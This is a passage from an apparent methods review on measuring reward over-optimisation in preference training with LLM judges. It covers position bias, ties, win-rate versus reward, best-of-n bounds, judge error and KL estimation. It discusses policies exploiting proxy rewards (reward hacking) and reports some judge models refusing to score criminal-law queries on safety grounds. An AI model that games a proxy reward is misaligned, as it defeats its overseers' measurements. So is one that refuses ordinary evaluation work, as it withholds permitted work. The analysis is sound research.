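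Another choice is whether the judge should reason at length before its verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points and multiplied the computation by about 1.8. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning problems and deliberately difficult chat pairs. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose from 95% to 96%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat pairs even with reasoning, so a judge can be too small to be useful.

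Longer texts gave a different result. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built a benchmark of responses averaging over 9,000 tokens, with expert judgements as the standard. Reasoning lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 58% to 53%. Neither benchmark consists of short summaries, so it makes sense to try the judge with and without reasoning on a sample of the study's own pairs.

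### The wording of the judge's prompt

The DPO paper contains a rare direct test of prompt wording. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The other prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details, and included the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise." With both prompts, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison first and then, on a new line, the letter A or B.

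Rafailov and colleagues used both prompts to compare three sets of summaries with those of a PPO policy at temperature 0. Switching from the simple prompt to the longer one raised the DPO policy's win rate from 47% to 54% and a supervised model's from 27% to 32%, while that of PPO at temperature 1 fell from 13% to 12%. The order of the three stayed the same, but DPO lost to PPO at temperature 0 under the simple prompt and beat it under the longer one.

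They preferred the longer prompt because the simple one led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, and because its win rates were generally further from those of human judges. The wording matters particularly in over-optimisation studies because responses often lengthen during DPO training, so the win rate may peak later if the prompt leads the judge to penalise padding less. A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one that gives the clearest rise and fall in win rate is in effect choosing the result.

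The prompt should therefore define what the study means by quality. The only criterion in the DPO paper's dialogue prompt was which response was "more helpful", although the dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The training labels could thus reward a refusal that the judge was not explicitly told to credit.

A detailed rubric can make a judge more accurate, but not always. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, a rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95%, a larger gain than reasoning gave. In the long-form benchmark, rubrics raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71% but lowered it on medical reviews. Rubrics probably work best where the criteria are easy to write down.

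### The order of the two responses

Many judges favour a response because of where it appears. Researchers measure this position bias by showing a judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and counting how often it picks the same position both times. Chen and colleagues measured it for eight judges in their long-form benchmark. The last column of the table gives agreement with human preferences on the creative-writing pairs, averaged over the two orders.

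| Judge | Same position, creative writing | Same position, medical reviews | Agreement, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% | 61.6% |
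| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 55.9% |

GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on nearly four in five creative-writing pairs. However, a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself far more often than Kimi-K2.6 but agreed with people slightly more. An inconsistent pair gets half credit on average. Leaving aside ties and failed calls, DeepSeek's consistent verdicts must therefore have matched people's about 72% of the time, and Kimi's about 57%.

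Response order affects the verdict less when responses are shorter. In the RewardBench tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge kept its verdict after the order was swapped 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. On ordinary chat, it did so 95% of the time in both modes, but on the difficult chat pairs only 73% without reasoning and 80% with it. Order seems to matter most when the responses are hard to tell apart, which is likely when a policy's win rate is near 50%.

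Suppose the judge picks the first response regardless of content in a fraction b of pairs, and the policy wins a fraction w of the rest. The observed win rate is (1 − b)w + b if the policy's response always comes first, and (1 − b)w if it always comes second. With w = 0.70 and b = 0.3, these are 0.79 and 0.49, so a fixed order can make a clearly better policy look tied with the reference.

Random order puts the policy first in half of the pairs, on average. It therefore wins half of those that position decides, and the expected rate is

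(1 − b)w + b/2,

which here is 0.49 + 0.15 = 0.64. A judge that always favoured the second response would give the same figure. The formula can also be written as 0.5 + (1 − b)(w − 0.5), which shows that position bias pulls every win rate towards 50% without favouring either side. With b = 0.787, the rate for GPT-4o mini on creative writing, a true 70% would appear as 54%.

If b stays constant during training, the curve becomes flatter but its peak doesn't move, whereas a changing b can also change the curve's shape. Suppose w stays at 0.70 while b rises from 0.1 to 0.5, perhaps because later responses are harder for the judge to compare. The observed win rate falls from 68% to 60%, although the policy still wins the same share of the pairs decided on content, so b is worth measuring at several checkpoints.

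Judging every pair in both orders and averaging gives the same expected win rate as random order, with less noise, because each inconsistent pair contributes exactly one half instead of a coin flip. It also measures b, the fraction of inconsistent pairs, but it takes twice as many judge calls. Using those calls to judge twice as many prompts in random order is often better. With an observed win rate of p, a random-order verdict has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging both orders reduces this by b/4, while doubling the prompts has the same effect as halving it. Near p = 0.5, averaging both orders therefore reduces noise more only if b exceeds about one half. The case for using both orders is stronger if prompts are scarce or responses are expensive to generate.

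Zhou and colleagues averaged over both answer orders for most of their tests, but to save money they ran GPT-5.1 in only one order when the two answers were in different languages. Randomising the order would have cost no more than using a fixed one.

Some researchers also look at consistent verdicts separately. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of scientific hypotheses, averages the two orders and also marks the comparisons in which both orders give the same verdict. Discarding the inconsistent pairs recovers w, which is 70% in the example. But if those pairs were close calls, 70% overstates the policy's lead. The remaining prompts may also differ from one checkpoint to the next. Dividing consistent wins by all pairs gives 49%, which looks like a draw even though the policy lost only 21% of pairs. The best main measure is the average over both orders, reported alongside the share of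 inconsistent pairs.

### Ties and missing verdicts

The prompts in the DPO paper allowed only A or B, so GPT-4 had to choose even between equally good summaries. Randomising the order spreads these forced choices evenly but adds some noise. If the judge may declare a tie, it usually counts as half a win. Suppose the policy wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Half credit gives a win rate of 60%, dropping the ties gives 62.5%, and counting only outright wins gives 50%. Any of these rules can work if used consistently, but only half credit ensures that the two sides' win rates always add up to 100% over all the prompts.

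Some judges also grade the size of a win, and studies convert these grades into scores differently. Both Don-Yehiya and colleagues and *Before the Action* use five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reduce them to 1, 0.5 and 0 when calculating a win rate, whereas *Before the Action* scores them as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If a policy narrowly wins 60% of comparisons and clearly loses the other 40%, its win rate is 60% but its graded score is 45%. The graded score uses more of the judge's output, but it is no longer the share of prompts on which the policy does better, so the two should not be plotted on the same axis.

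Judges sometimes return no verdict. Chen and colleagues found that some judges could not fit long inputs and that others refused on safety grounds, mostly when the query concerned criminal law. They counted these cases as errors, which makes sense in a test of judges. In an over-optimisation study, however, an over-trained policy may produce more of the long or strange text that causes these failures. Counting them as losses for the policy could therefore create a false decline, while dropping them could hide a real one.

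The researcher can retry a failed judge call, count any remaining failures as half a win, and report how many there were. Recalculating the win rate with all failures as losses and then as wins shows how much they could change it. With 8 failures in 256 prompts, the range is about 3 percentage points. Some failures are caused by the program that reads the verdict. If it searches for the first capital A in the judge's output, it may find the beginning of an ordinary sentence, so it should read only the line reserved for the answer.

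### One comparison, from two responses to a score

The comparison for the question "what is 7 plus 2" illustrates the process. The DPO policy answered nine, which is correct, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The reference answer was "11". The random draw labelled the policy's response A and the reference answer B, and the prompt asked GPT-4 which was more helpful. GPT-4 chose B, writing that it was direct and accurate while A was overly complicated and wrong.

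The program reads the letter B, looks up which response had that label, and records a loss for the policy, which scores 0 on this prompt. If the study judged each pair in both orders, the program would then send the pair again with the reference answer as A. A verdict of A would leave the score at 0, and a verdict of B would raise it to 0.5. The policy's arithmetic was right, so the 0 is the judge's mistake. The researcher can find it only if the program saved both responses and GPT-4's explanation along with the score.

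## What a win rate says about reward

Each verdict scores the policy 0, 0.5 or 1 on one prompt, and the win rate is the average of these scores. A gold reward model gives each response a number with no fixed limits, and over-optimisation studies average those numbers. The two averages usually move together, but they can show different amounts of improvement, and sometimes only one of them shows any improvement at all.

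The Bradley–Terry model connects them. If the judge's choices follow that model, there is a reward function r for which the expected win rate is

w = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))],

where y is the policy's response, y_ref is the reference answer and the average runs over prompts and responses. This r describes the judge's preferences. It matches the gold reward only if the judge and the source of the training labels want the same things.

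Some judges always give the same verdict on a given pair. For these judges, a step function replaces σ, so any lead in reward counts as a full win, and the effects described below are stronger.

### Saturation

As the policy's reward lead over the reference answer grows from 0 to 1, its win rate rises 23 points, from 50% to 73%. Growth from 2 to 3 adds only 7 points, because the policy already wins 88% of the time at a lead of 2.

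If the lead is the same on every prompt, saturation can't move the peak of the curve, since the win rate rises and falls with the lead. But it affects how deep a decline looks. The win rate drops 23 points when a policy's lead shrinks from 1 to 0, but only 7 when it shrinks from 3 to 2, although the loss of reward is the same. A policy that wins nearly always could therefore get much worse while its win-rate curve stays almost flat.

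Taking the log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)), undoes the saturation when the lead is uniform. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that 61% of the peak gain remains at twice the peak's distance, but the win rate this implies depends on whether the formula is applied to the win rate or to its log-odds. If the win rate starts at 50% and peaks at 95%, the predicted rate at twice the distance is 78% using the win rate and 86% using the log-odds. For the earlier example, which starts at 30% and peaks at 50%, both versions predict 42%, so the choice hardly matters in the middle of the range.

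### Uneven leads

Real policies do better on some prompts than on others, so a win rate can rank two policies in the opposite order to their mean rewards. Suppose policy A is always 1 unit above the reference answer. It wins 73% of comparisons. Policy B is 4 units above on half the prompts and 1 below on the rest. Its mean lead is 1.5 units, but it wins only 63% of comparisons, because a large lead wins only slightly more often than a moderate one. Converting the win rates to log-odds doesn't correct the ranking, because it gives A a lead of 1 and B a lead of 0.5.

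If training gradually turned a policy like A into one like B, the win rate would fall by 10 percentage points while the mean reward rose. Someone who plotted only the win rate would wrongly report over-optimisation. They could also miss real over-optimisation. For example, a policy might lead the reference answer by 1 unit on nine prompts in ten but produce gibberish on the tenth, scoring 20 units below the reference. Its mean lead would be −1.1, but it would still win 66% of comparisons, only 7 percentage points less than A.

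The mean reward may not be the better guide in the last case. A deficit of 20 units corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one. No set of comparisons could confirm those odds, so the figure would come from the reward model's extrapolation. The win rate limits the influence of such numbers, but it treats a disaster like any other loss. A researcher who worries about disasters should count them separately.

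Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much win rates and average utility can disagree. In their model, people assign each option a utility between 0 and 1, and prefer one option to another with probability σ(k × the difference in utility). They construct a case where a small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the majority gives that option 0 and all others the same tiny positive utility. The group sizes are chosen so that every option wins exactly half of its comparisons with each other option. With k = 5, the minority's option has about 2.5 times the average utility of the rest, but no number of comparisons can identify it if each person supplies only one.

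Another of their results limits the loss. At k = 5, the option with the highest win rate against a random mix of the options has at least about a sixth of the best available average utility. These are worst cases, and typical losses should be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues apply the argument to chatbot leaderboards, where both users and prompts vary. With a single judge, the variation comes from the prompts, so a policy may be far better on a few prompts and slightly worse on most.

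### The reference answer and inconsistent preferences

Which of these two policies has the higher win rate depends on the reference answers. If the reward of every reference answer rises by 1 unit, policy A ties with the reference on every prompt and wins 50% of comparisons. Policy B is then 3 units above the reference on half the prompts and 2 below on the rest, and wins 54%. B has overtaken A, although neither policy has changed and the judge has made no mistakes.

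Intransitive judges add to the problem. A judge is intransitive if it prefers response 1 to response 2, and 2 to 3, but 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles. It also determines the probability of preferring 1 to 3 from the other two probabilities, because the odds multiply. If the judge prefers 1 to 2 with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5) and 2 to 3 with probability 0.7 (odds of 2.33), the model requires it to prefer 1 to 3 with odds of 3.5, or a probability of 0.78.

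*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a judge's preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It used the AlpacaEval prompts and the judge's probabilities for its two possible verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of prompts when it compared three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when the three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so on 21–23% of prompts, whichever models it compared. Position bias accounted for much of this, but GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where none of its preferences depended on the order of the responses.

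The rates vary with the task and the judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which used news summaries, reports averages between 0.8% and 4.1% for four judges. Most of its documents had no violations, but a few with very similar summaries had many.

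Xu and colleagues found no cycles in preferences among 20 models when they averaged over all prompts, but the win rates still didn't follow the multiplication rule. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The rule predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. When the researchers ranked the models against a single opponent, using each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list.

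They interpret this as intransitivity in the judge, but a consistent judge can produce the same pattern when one model's lead over another varies across prompts. Suppose model 1 is 2 units above model 2 on half the prompts and 2 below on the rest, so that each wins 50% of the time. Model 2 is always 1 unit above model 3 and beats it 73% of the time. The rule predicts that model 1 will also beat model 3 73% of the time, but it wins only 61%, because it is 3 units above model 3 on half the prompts and 1 below on the others. Part of the instability in the rankings may therefore come from averaging over prompts. Some of it must also come from close models swapping places by chance.

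Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model to the results. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. For five checkpoints and one set of reference answers, it would require 15 sets of comparisons instead of five. Repeating the curve with a second set of reference answers of different quality is a precaution that needs fewer comparisons. If the peak stays in the same place, the choice of reference answers probably doesn't explain it.

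### The case for starting from the win rate

The discussion above treats reward as the real quantity and the win rate as a distorted view of it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue the reverse. Preference data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and choices, with no rewards. A reward function appears only when someone assumes the choices follow a model such as Bradley–Terry.

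They set two requirements for any score of a policy that rests on preference data alone. First, with one prompt, one response and one reference answer, the score must rise with the probability that the response wins. Second, the score must weight prompts, responses and reference answers by how often each occurs. They proved that the only scores meeting both requirements have the form

E[h(p(y beats y_ref))],

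where h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the policy's mean reward minus that of the reference answers. IPO rests on a similar idea. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, its derivation starts from the probability of beating a fixed policy, with a KL penalty and no reward.

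The theorem treats the two measures alike, so they disagree about policies A and B because they use different choices of h. A is better under the ordinary win rate, and B is better under the log-odds. The theorem doesn't determine which h to use, so it cannot settle which policy is better. It does show that the mean reward needs an extra assumption that the win rate does not.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. If no reward function fits exactly, changing which pairs people compare can therefore change the fitted reward, even if nobody's preferences change. Scores fitted to a tournament between models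 have the same weakness. A gold reward model trained on human choices thus summarises those choices in a way that depends partly on how they were collected.

The argument gives LLM judges less support than it may appear to, because the theorem concerns the win rate according to whoever made the choices in the data. In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, human labellers made those choices, but GPT-4 decided the win rates. By Zhang and Ranganath's reasoning, the grounded measure would have been a win rate decided by the labellers, and GPT-4's verdicts are a substitute for it.

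Their analysis also explains why the DPO loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. This is partly because the loss covers only responses in the dataset. But they showed that using fresh samples from the policy would not fully fix the problem, because the loss is not a win rate for any h. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

For each of two datasets, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model, then used it both to relabel the preferences and to measure win rates against the starting policy. In 24 settings they also ran reinforcement learning directly on the judge's preferences, so there was no proxy error to exploit. The policy's final win rate was still below 50% in nine of them, sometimes only narrowly. Across all their reinforcement-learning runs, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of h or the strength of the penalty did, and they attribute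 this to the difficulty of the optimisation. A low win rate can therefore result from failed training rather than over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward can distinguish the two, because over-optimisation requires it to keep rising.

### A benchmark from best-of-n sampling

If the reference answers are samples from the reference policy, and the judge ranks the responses to each prompt consistently, the win rate equals the average percentile of the policy's responses among those of the reference policy (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). A response that beats 80% of the reference policy's responses contributes 0.8 to this average, regardless of how much higher its reward is.

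Best-of-n sampling shows how high a win rate could be at a given KL divergence. Suppose it uses the judge's own ranking to choose from n responses drawn from the reference policy, and the reference answer is one more draw from the same policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the one the judge ranks highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n.

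| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 2.43 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are upper bounds. Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, had treated the KL formula as exact, but it overstates the divergence when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the n samples. If there are only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the reference answer is often the same response and ties count as half. For long responses sampled at temperature 1, where any exact wording is very unlikely, both formulas should be accurate for moderate n.

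Best-of-n wins nearly as often as any policy can at the same KL divergence. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the policy with the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL. At 1.40 nats, that policy wins 90.95% of comparisons, against 90.91% for best-of-10. At the divergence of best-of-2, its advantage is about 1 percentage point.

A trained policy will usually fall far below this benchmark. For example, a policy that diverges from its reference policy by 20 nats and beats it 80% of the time has the same win rate as best-of-4, which needs only 0.64 nats. This gap alone doesn't mean that the policy is over-optimised, because much of its divergence may come from changes that don't affect the judge's choices, such as favouring a particular opening phrase. The benchmark is more useful for comparing training methods, since it shows how much of each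 method's divergence contributes to its win rate.

The win rate saturates again in the bottom rows of the table. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds only 0.9 points to it, but if the rewards follow a normal distribution, the mean reward of the chosen response rises substantially, from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above average. Comparisons with the reference policy are therefore a poor way to study strong optimisation.

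### Constant and growing judge error

The judge's verdicts may also be wrong by the gold standard. Let w now be the share of prompts on which the policy's response really is better, and suppose the judge gets a fraction e of its verdicts wrong, equally often in both directions. The policy then receives credit for (1 − e)w true wins and e(1 − w) false ones, and the observed win rate is

e + (1 − 2e)w.

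If the judge picks the wrong response in a fraction e = 0.2 of pairs, a fall in the true win rate w from 70% to 60% appears as a fall from 62% to 56%. The curve is flatter, but its peak stays in place, because the observed rate still rises and falls with w as long as e is below one half. Position bias under random ordering is a special case. A judge that decides by position in a fraction b of pairs is wrong in half of those, so e = b/2.

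The errors may also favour one side. A judge that misses 10% of the policy's true wins and turns 30% of its true losses into wins gives an observed rate of 0.3 + 0.6w. A policy that truly wins 50% then appears to win 60%, so an observed rate above 50% is weak evidence that the true rate is too. The observed rate still peaks where the true rate does. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites similar findings for rankings of models, where a judge with consistent biases can distort the scores and still preserve the order.

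An error that changes during training can shift the apparent peak. If e grows with d but remains symmetrical, it pulls the observed win rate further towards 50%. The apparent peak then comes too early if the true win rate is above 50% at the true peak, and too late if it is below. The shift is small near 50%, which is another reason to choose reference answers that the policy beats about half the time.

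One-sided error that grows can do more damage. As an illustration with made-up numbers, let the true gain in win rate follow the reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05. It peaks at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 37 points. Now suppose the judge increasingly overrates the policy, by cd with c = 0.01. The observed gain is

d(α − β log d) + cd = d(α + c − β log d).

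The peak distance changes by a factor of e^(c/β), which is 1.22 here. The apparent peak moves to d = 9.0, or about 81 nats, where the apparent gain is 45 points. If the judge instead increasingly underrates the policy, with c = −0.01, the apparent peak is at about 37 nats.

The observed curve has the same form as the true one, with α + c in place of α, so we can't tell from a perfect fit to the formula whether the judge's error is growing. Using more prompts wouldn't help, because it would only locate the wrong peak more precisely.

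How much the judge's error matters depends on the purpose of the study. Stopping training at the apparent peak of 81 nats gives a true gain of 36 points instead of 37, because the curve is flat near its top. But the error could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a heavily trained policy is still worth using. At d = 20, or about 400 nats, the true gain is gone, while the gain measured by the judge is still 20 points.

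The linear form of the error is an assumption, though a reasonable one to try. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If the judge shares some of the proxy's biases, such as favouring longer responses, the amount by which it overrates the policy may grow in a similar way. Human labels on responses from several checkpoints would show whether this happens.

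### Errors among the best responses

A judge or reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on the responses that the optimised policy produces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this for the proxy reward. They ranked the reference policy's responses by gold reward from 0 to 1, then misordered some of them in the proxy's ranking. Reordering the responses doesn't change the distribution of proxy scores, so at a given penalty the KL divergence is the same for every kind of mistake and only the gold reward differs. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the responses that the proxy ranks highest.

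Their formulas let us compare two proxies directly. The first ranks the worse half of the responses correctly and the better half backwards, and the second does the opposite. The win rates are against the reference policy, with gold reward deciding which response wins.

| Proxy | 0.58 nats | 2.0 nats | Limit at high KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 79% | 95% | 100% |
| Better half backwards | 63% | 55% | 50% |
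| Worse half backwards | 78% | 95% | 100% |

A proxy's mistakes about good responses produce the familiar rise and fall, with a peak near 0.6 nats of divergence, while its mistakes about bad responses barely matter because the policy soon stops producing such responses. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergence.

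They then tried to improve reward models in that region. Their rewards came from rubrics, lists of criteria that one language model writes for each prompt and another checks. When the rubric writer could compare several strong and varied responses before revising its criteria, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 31% to 40% on general prompts and from 22% to 34% on medical ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This removed one source of mismatch, but part of the gain could reflect GPT-4.1's own preferences.

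The same reasoning applies to the judge that stands in for gold reward. Late in training, the policy mostly writes responses that its proxy ranks very highly and that the reference policy would rarely produce. The judge's accuracy on those responses determines the right-hand side of the curve, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy there. Even if the judge's error rate on each kind of response stays constant, its overall error rate can grow along the curve because the mix of responses changes. Any test of the judge should include pairs from the most heavily trained checkpoints.

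The analysis assumes that the proxy score depends only on the gold reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. It also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy for the proxy. DPO can move probability to responses far outside its training data, so its failures need not fit this analysis.

Gold reward can rise again after it falls. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or above the 99th, and bad otherwise. Under best-of-n sampling on the proxy, the chance of returning a good response is 31% at n = 1, 42% at n = 3, 18% at n = 15 and 63% at n = 100. The gold reward for the riddle in the experiment by Gao and colleagues followed a similar path. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under such sampling, the true reward either moves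 in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is. The example shows that the theorem, as stated, is too general. Averaging over many prompts probably hides most such recoveries, but a curve that has turned down can in principle turn up again beyond the last checkpoint.

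## Measuring the curve and deciding whether it turns down

Each point on an over-optimisation curve combines an estimated win rate with an estimated distance from the reference policy. Noise in the win rate is usually the bigger problem, and with 256 prompts it can easily be as large as the decline a study is meant to detect.

### Estimating the distance

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, so researchers can't compute it exactly. They estimate it by averaging the log-ratio, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), over sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) writes the log-ratio as a sum with one term per token.

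The estimate is right on average, but noise in the terms builds up over a long response. Suppose each token's term varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The total has a standard deviation of 2.1 nats for a 50-token summary and 6.7 nats for a 500-token answer. Averaging over 256 prompts reduces these to 0.13 and 0.42 nats. Longer answers will usually have a larger divergence, so the relative error need not be worse. Close to the reference policy, however, the estimate can be negative, which leaves its square root, d, undefined.

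In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tested several KL estimators on a small DPO-trained model that continued film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the usual estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Their estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. It can't be negative and needs no extra passes through the models. Its standard deviation was 0.11, about what the usual method would give with twice as many responses.

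Many training libraries use another estimator, which adds r − 1 to the log-ratio, where r = π_ref/π. The added term averages zero, and the resulting estimate is never negative. Shah and colleagues describe this version as less noisy when applied token by token. Amini and colleagues applied it to whole responses and got 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The standard deviation is large because r becomes enormous when the policy produces a response that is much more likely under the reference policy.

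The horizontal error is small with either of the better estimators. An error of 0.16 nats in a divergence of 6.76 nats changes d by only 0.03. Plotting the average divergence per token, which some programs report, is a more serious mistake, because the formulas for the curve need the total per response.

Researchers call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse divergence and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward divergence. The two are sensitive to different changes in the policy. Suppose the reference policy splits its responses evenly between two kinds, and training cuts the second kind to 1%. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 nats and the forward divergence is 1.61. If training instead raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one half, the reverse divergence is 6.2 nats and the forward divergence is 0.69.

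The reverse divergence is therefore the better horizontal axis for DPO, where the main worry is that probability moves to new responses. The forward divergence takes less compute to track, because one stored set of the reference policy's responses can be reused for every checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues used the preferred summaries instead, which can replace such a set only to the extent that the reference policy had learned to write like them.

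### Where the points come from

The points on a curve come from runs with different values of β, from checkpoints within each run, or both. Because d is an outcome of training, anything that makes a run go badly can both increase its divergence and lower its win rate.

Pooling points from different runs can create a hump. Suppose a strongly penalised run climbs from 40% at d = 1 to 55% at d = 3, while a weakly penalised one climbs from 42% at d = 4 to 48% at d = 6. Both runs are improving, but a single curve fitted to the four points can rise and then fall. Pooling can also hide a decline. If one run falls steadily from 52% to 40% while another rises steadily from 40% to 52% over the same distances, their average stays at 46%.

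Points at the same distance may still not be comparable. A checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through a weakly penalised run has been trained on much less data than the final model of a strongly penalised one. Drawing a separate line for each run, with the points joined in training order, is safer.

Repeating a run with a different random seed also changes the result. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with 1 billion parameters, varying only the initial weights in ten and only the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run. On one science benchmark, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 percentage points. These were pretraining runs, so the size of the variation may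 not carry over to DPO, but the results suggest a quick first check. If scores vary widely between neighbouring checkpoints, they will probably vary widely between seeds too.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their own reinforcement-learning method, KLQ, in preference training at a range of penalty strengths. The final reward did not rise steadily with KL divergence, which they attributed to noise in training. Over-optimisation could not have caused the dips, because the reward came from the same model that training optimised. If they had plotted a judge's win rate instead, a reader might well have attributed similar dips to over-optimisation.

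### How many prompts a decline needs

The standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, it is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. If two checkpoints are judged on separate sets of 256 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 4.4 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the number of prompts:

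n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For independent samples near 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a 5-point fall therefore takes about 1,570 prompts per checkpoint. With 256 prompts, the fall would have to be about 12 points.

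Judging both checkpoints on the same prompts usually reduces this number, because a paired comparison cancels out the variation in prompt difficulty that the checkpoints share. If every verdict is a win or a loss, V equals the share of prompts on which the two verdicts differ, minus the square of the difference in win rates. The table shows how many prompts are then needed to detect a 5-point fall.

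| Share of prompts with different verdicts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,560 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. By this rule, the study would need about 785 prompts. Wang's benchmarks scored answers as right or wrong, so a researcher should check the rule against a pilot set of win rates.

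Suppose a paired test on 256 prompts finds that the earlier checkpoint alone beats the reference answer 45 times and the later one alone does so 32 times. The win rate has fallen by 13/256, or 5.1 percentage points. Dividing 13 by √(45 + 32) gives 1.5, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With four times as many prompts and the same proportions, the result would be 3.0.

Using the same random order of responses for every checkpoint on a given prompt reduces the noise further. When the judge decides by position, any two checkpoints then get the same verdict on that prompt, so it doesn't affect the difference between their win rates.

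A study can also sample several responses per prompt, which reduces the noise from the policy's random sampling but not the noise from the choice of prompts. Suppose, as in an example of Miller's, that the policy's chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints. With 256 prompts, the smallest fall that a study can reliably detect is 11.3 points with one response per prompt, 7.1 with four and 6.0 with ten. (Miller's own figures for a similar case are slightly too high, because the article gives one variance as 1/9 when its assumptions imply 1/12.) One response to each of 1,024 prompts takes as many judge calls as four responses to each of 256, but lowers the smallest detectable fall to 5.7 points, so adding prompts is better if more are available.

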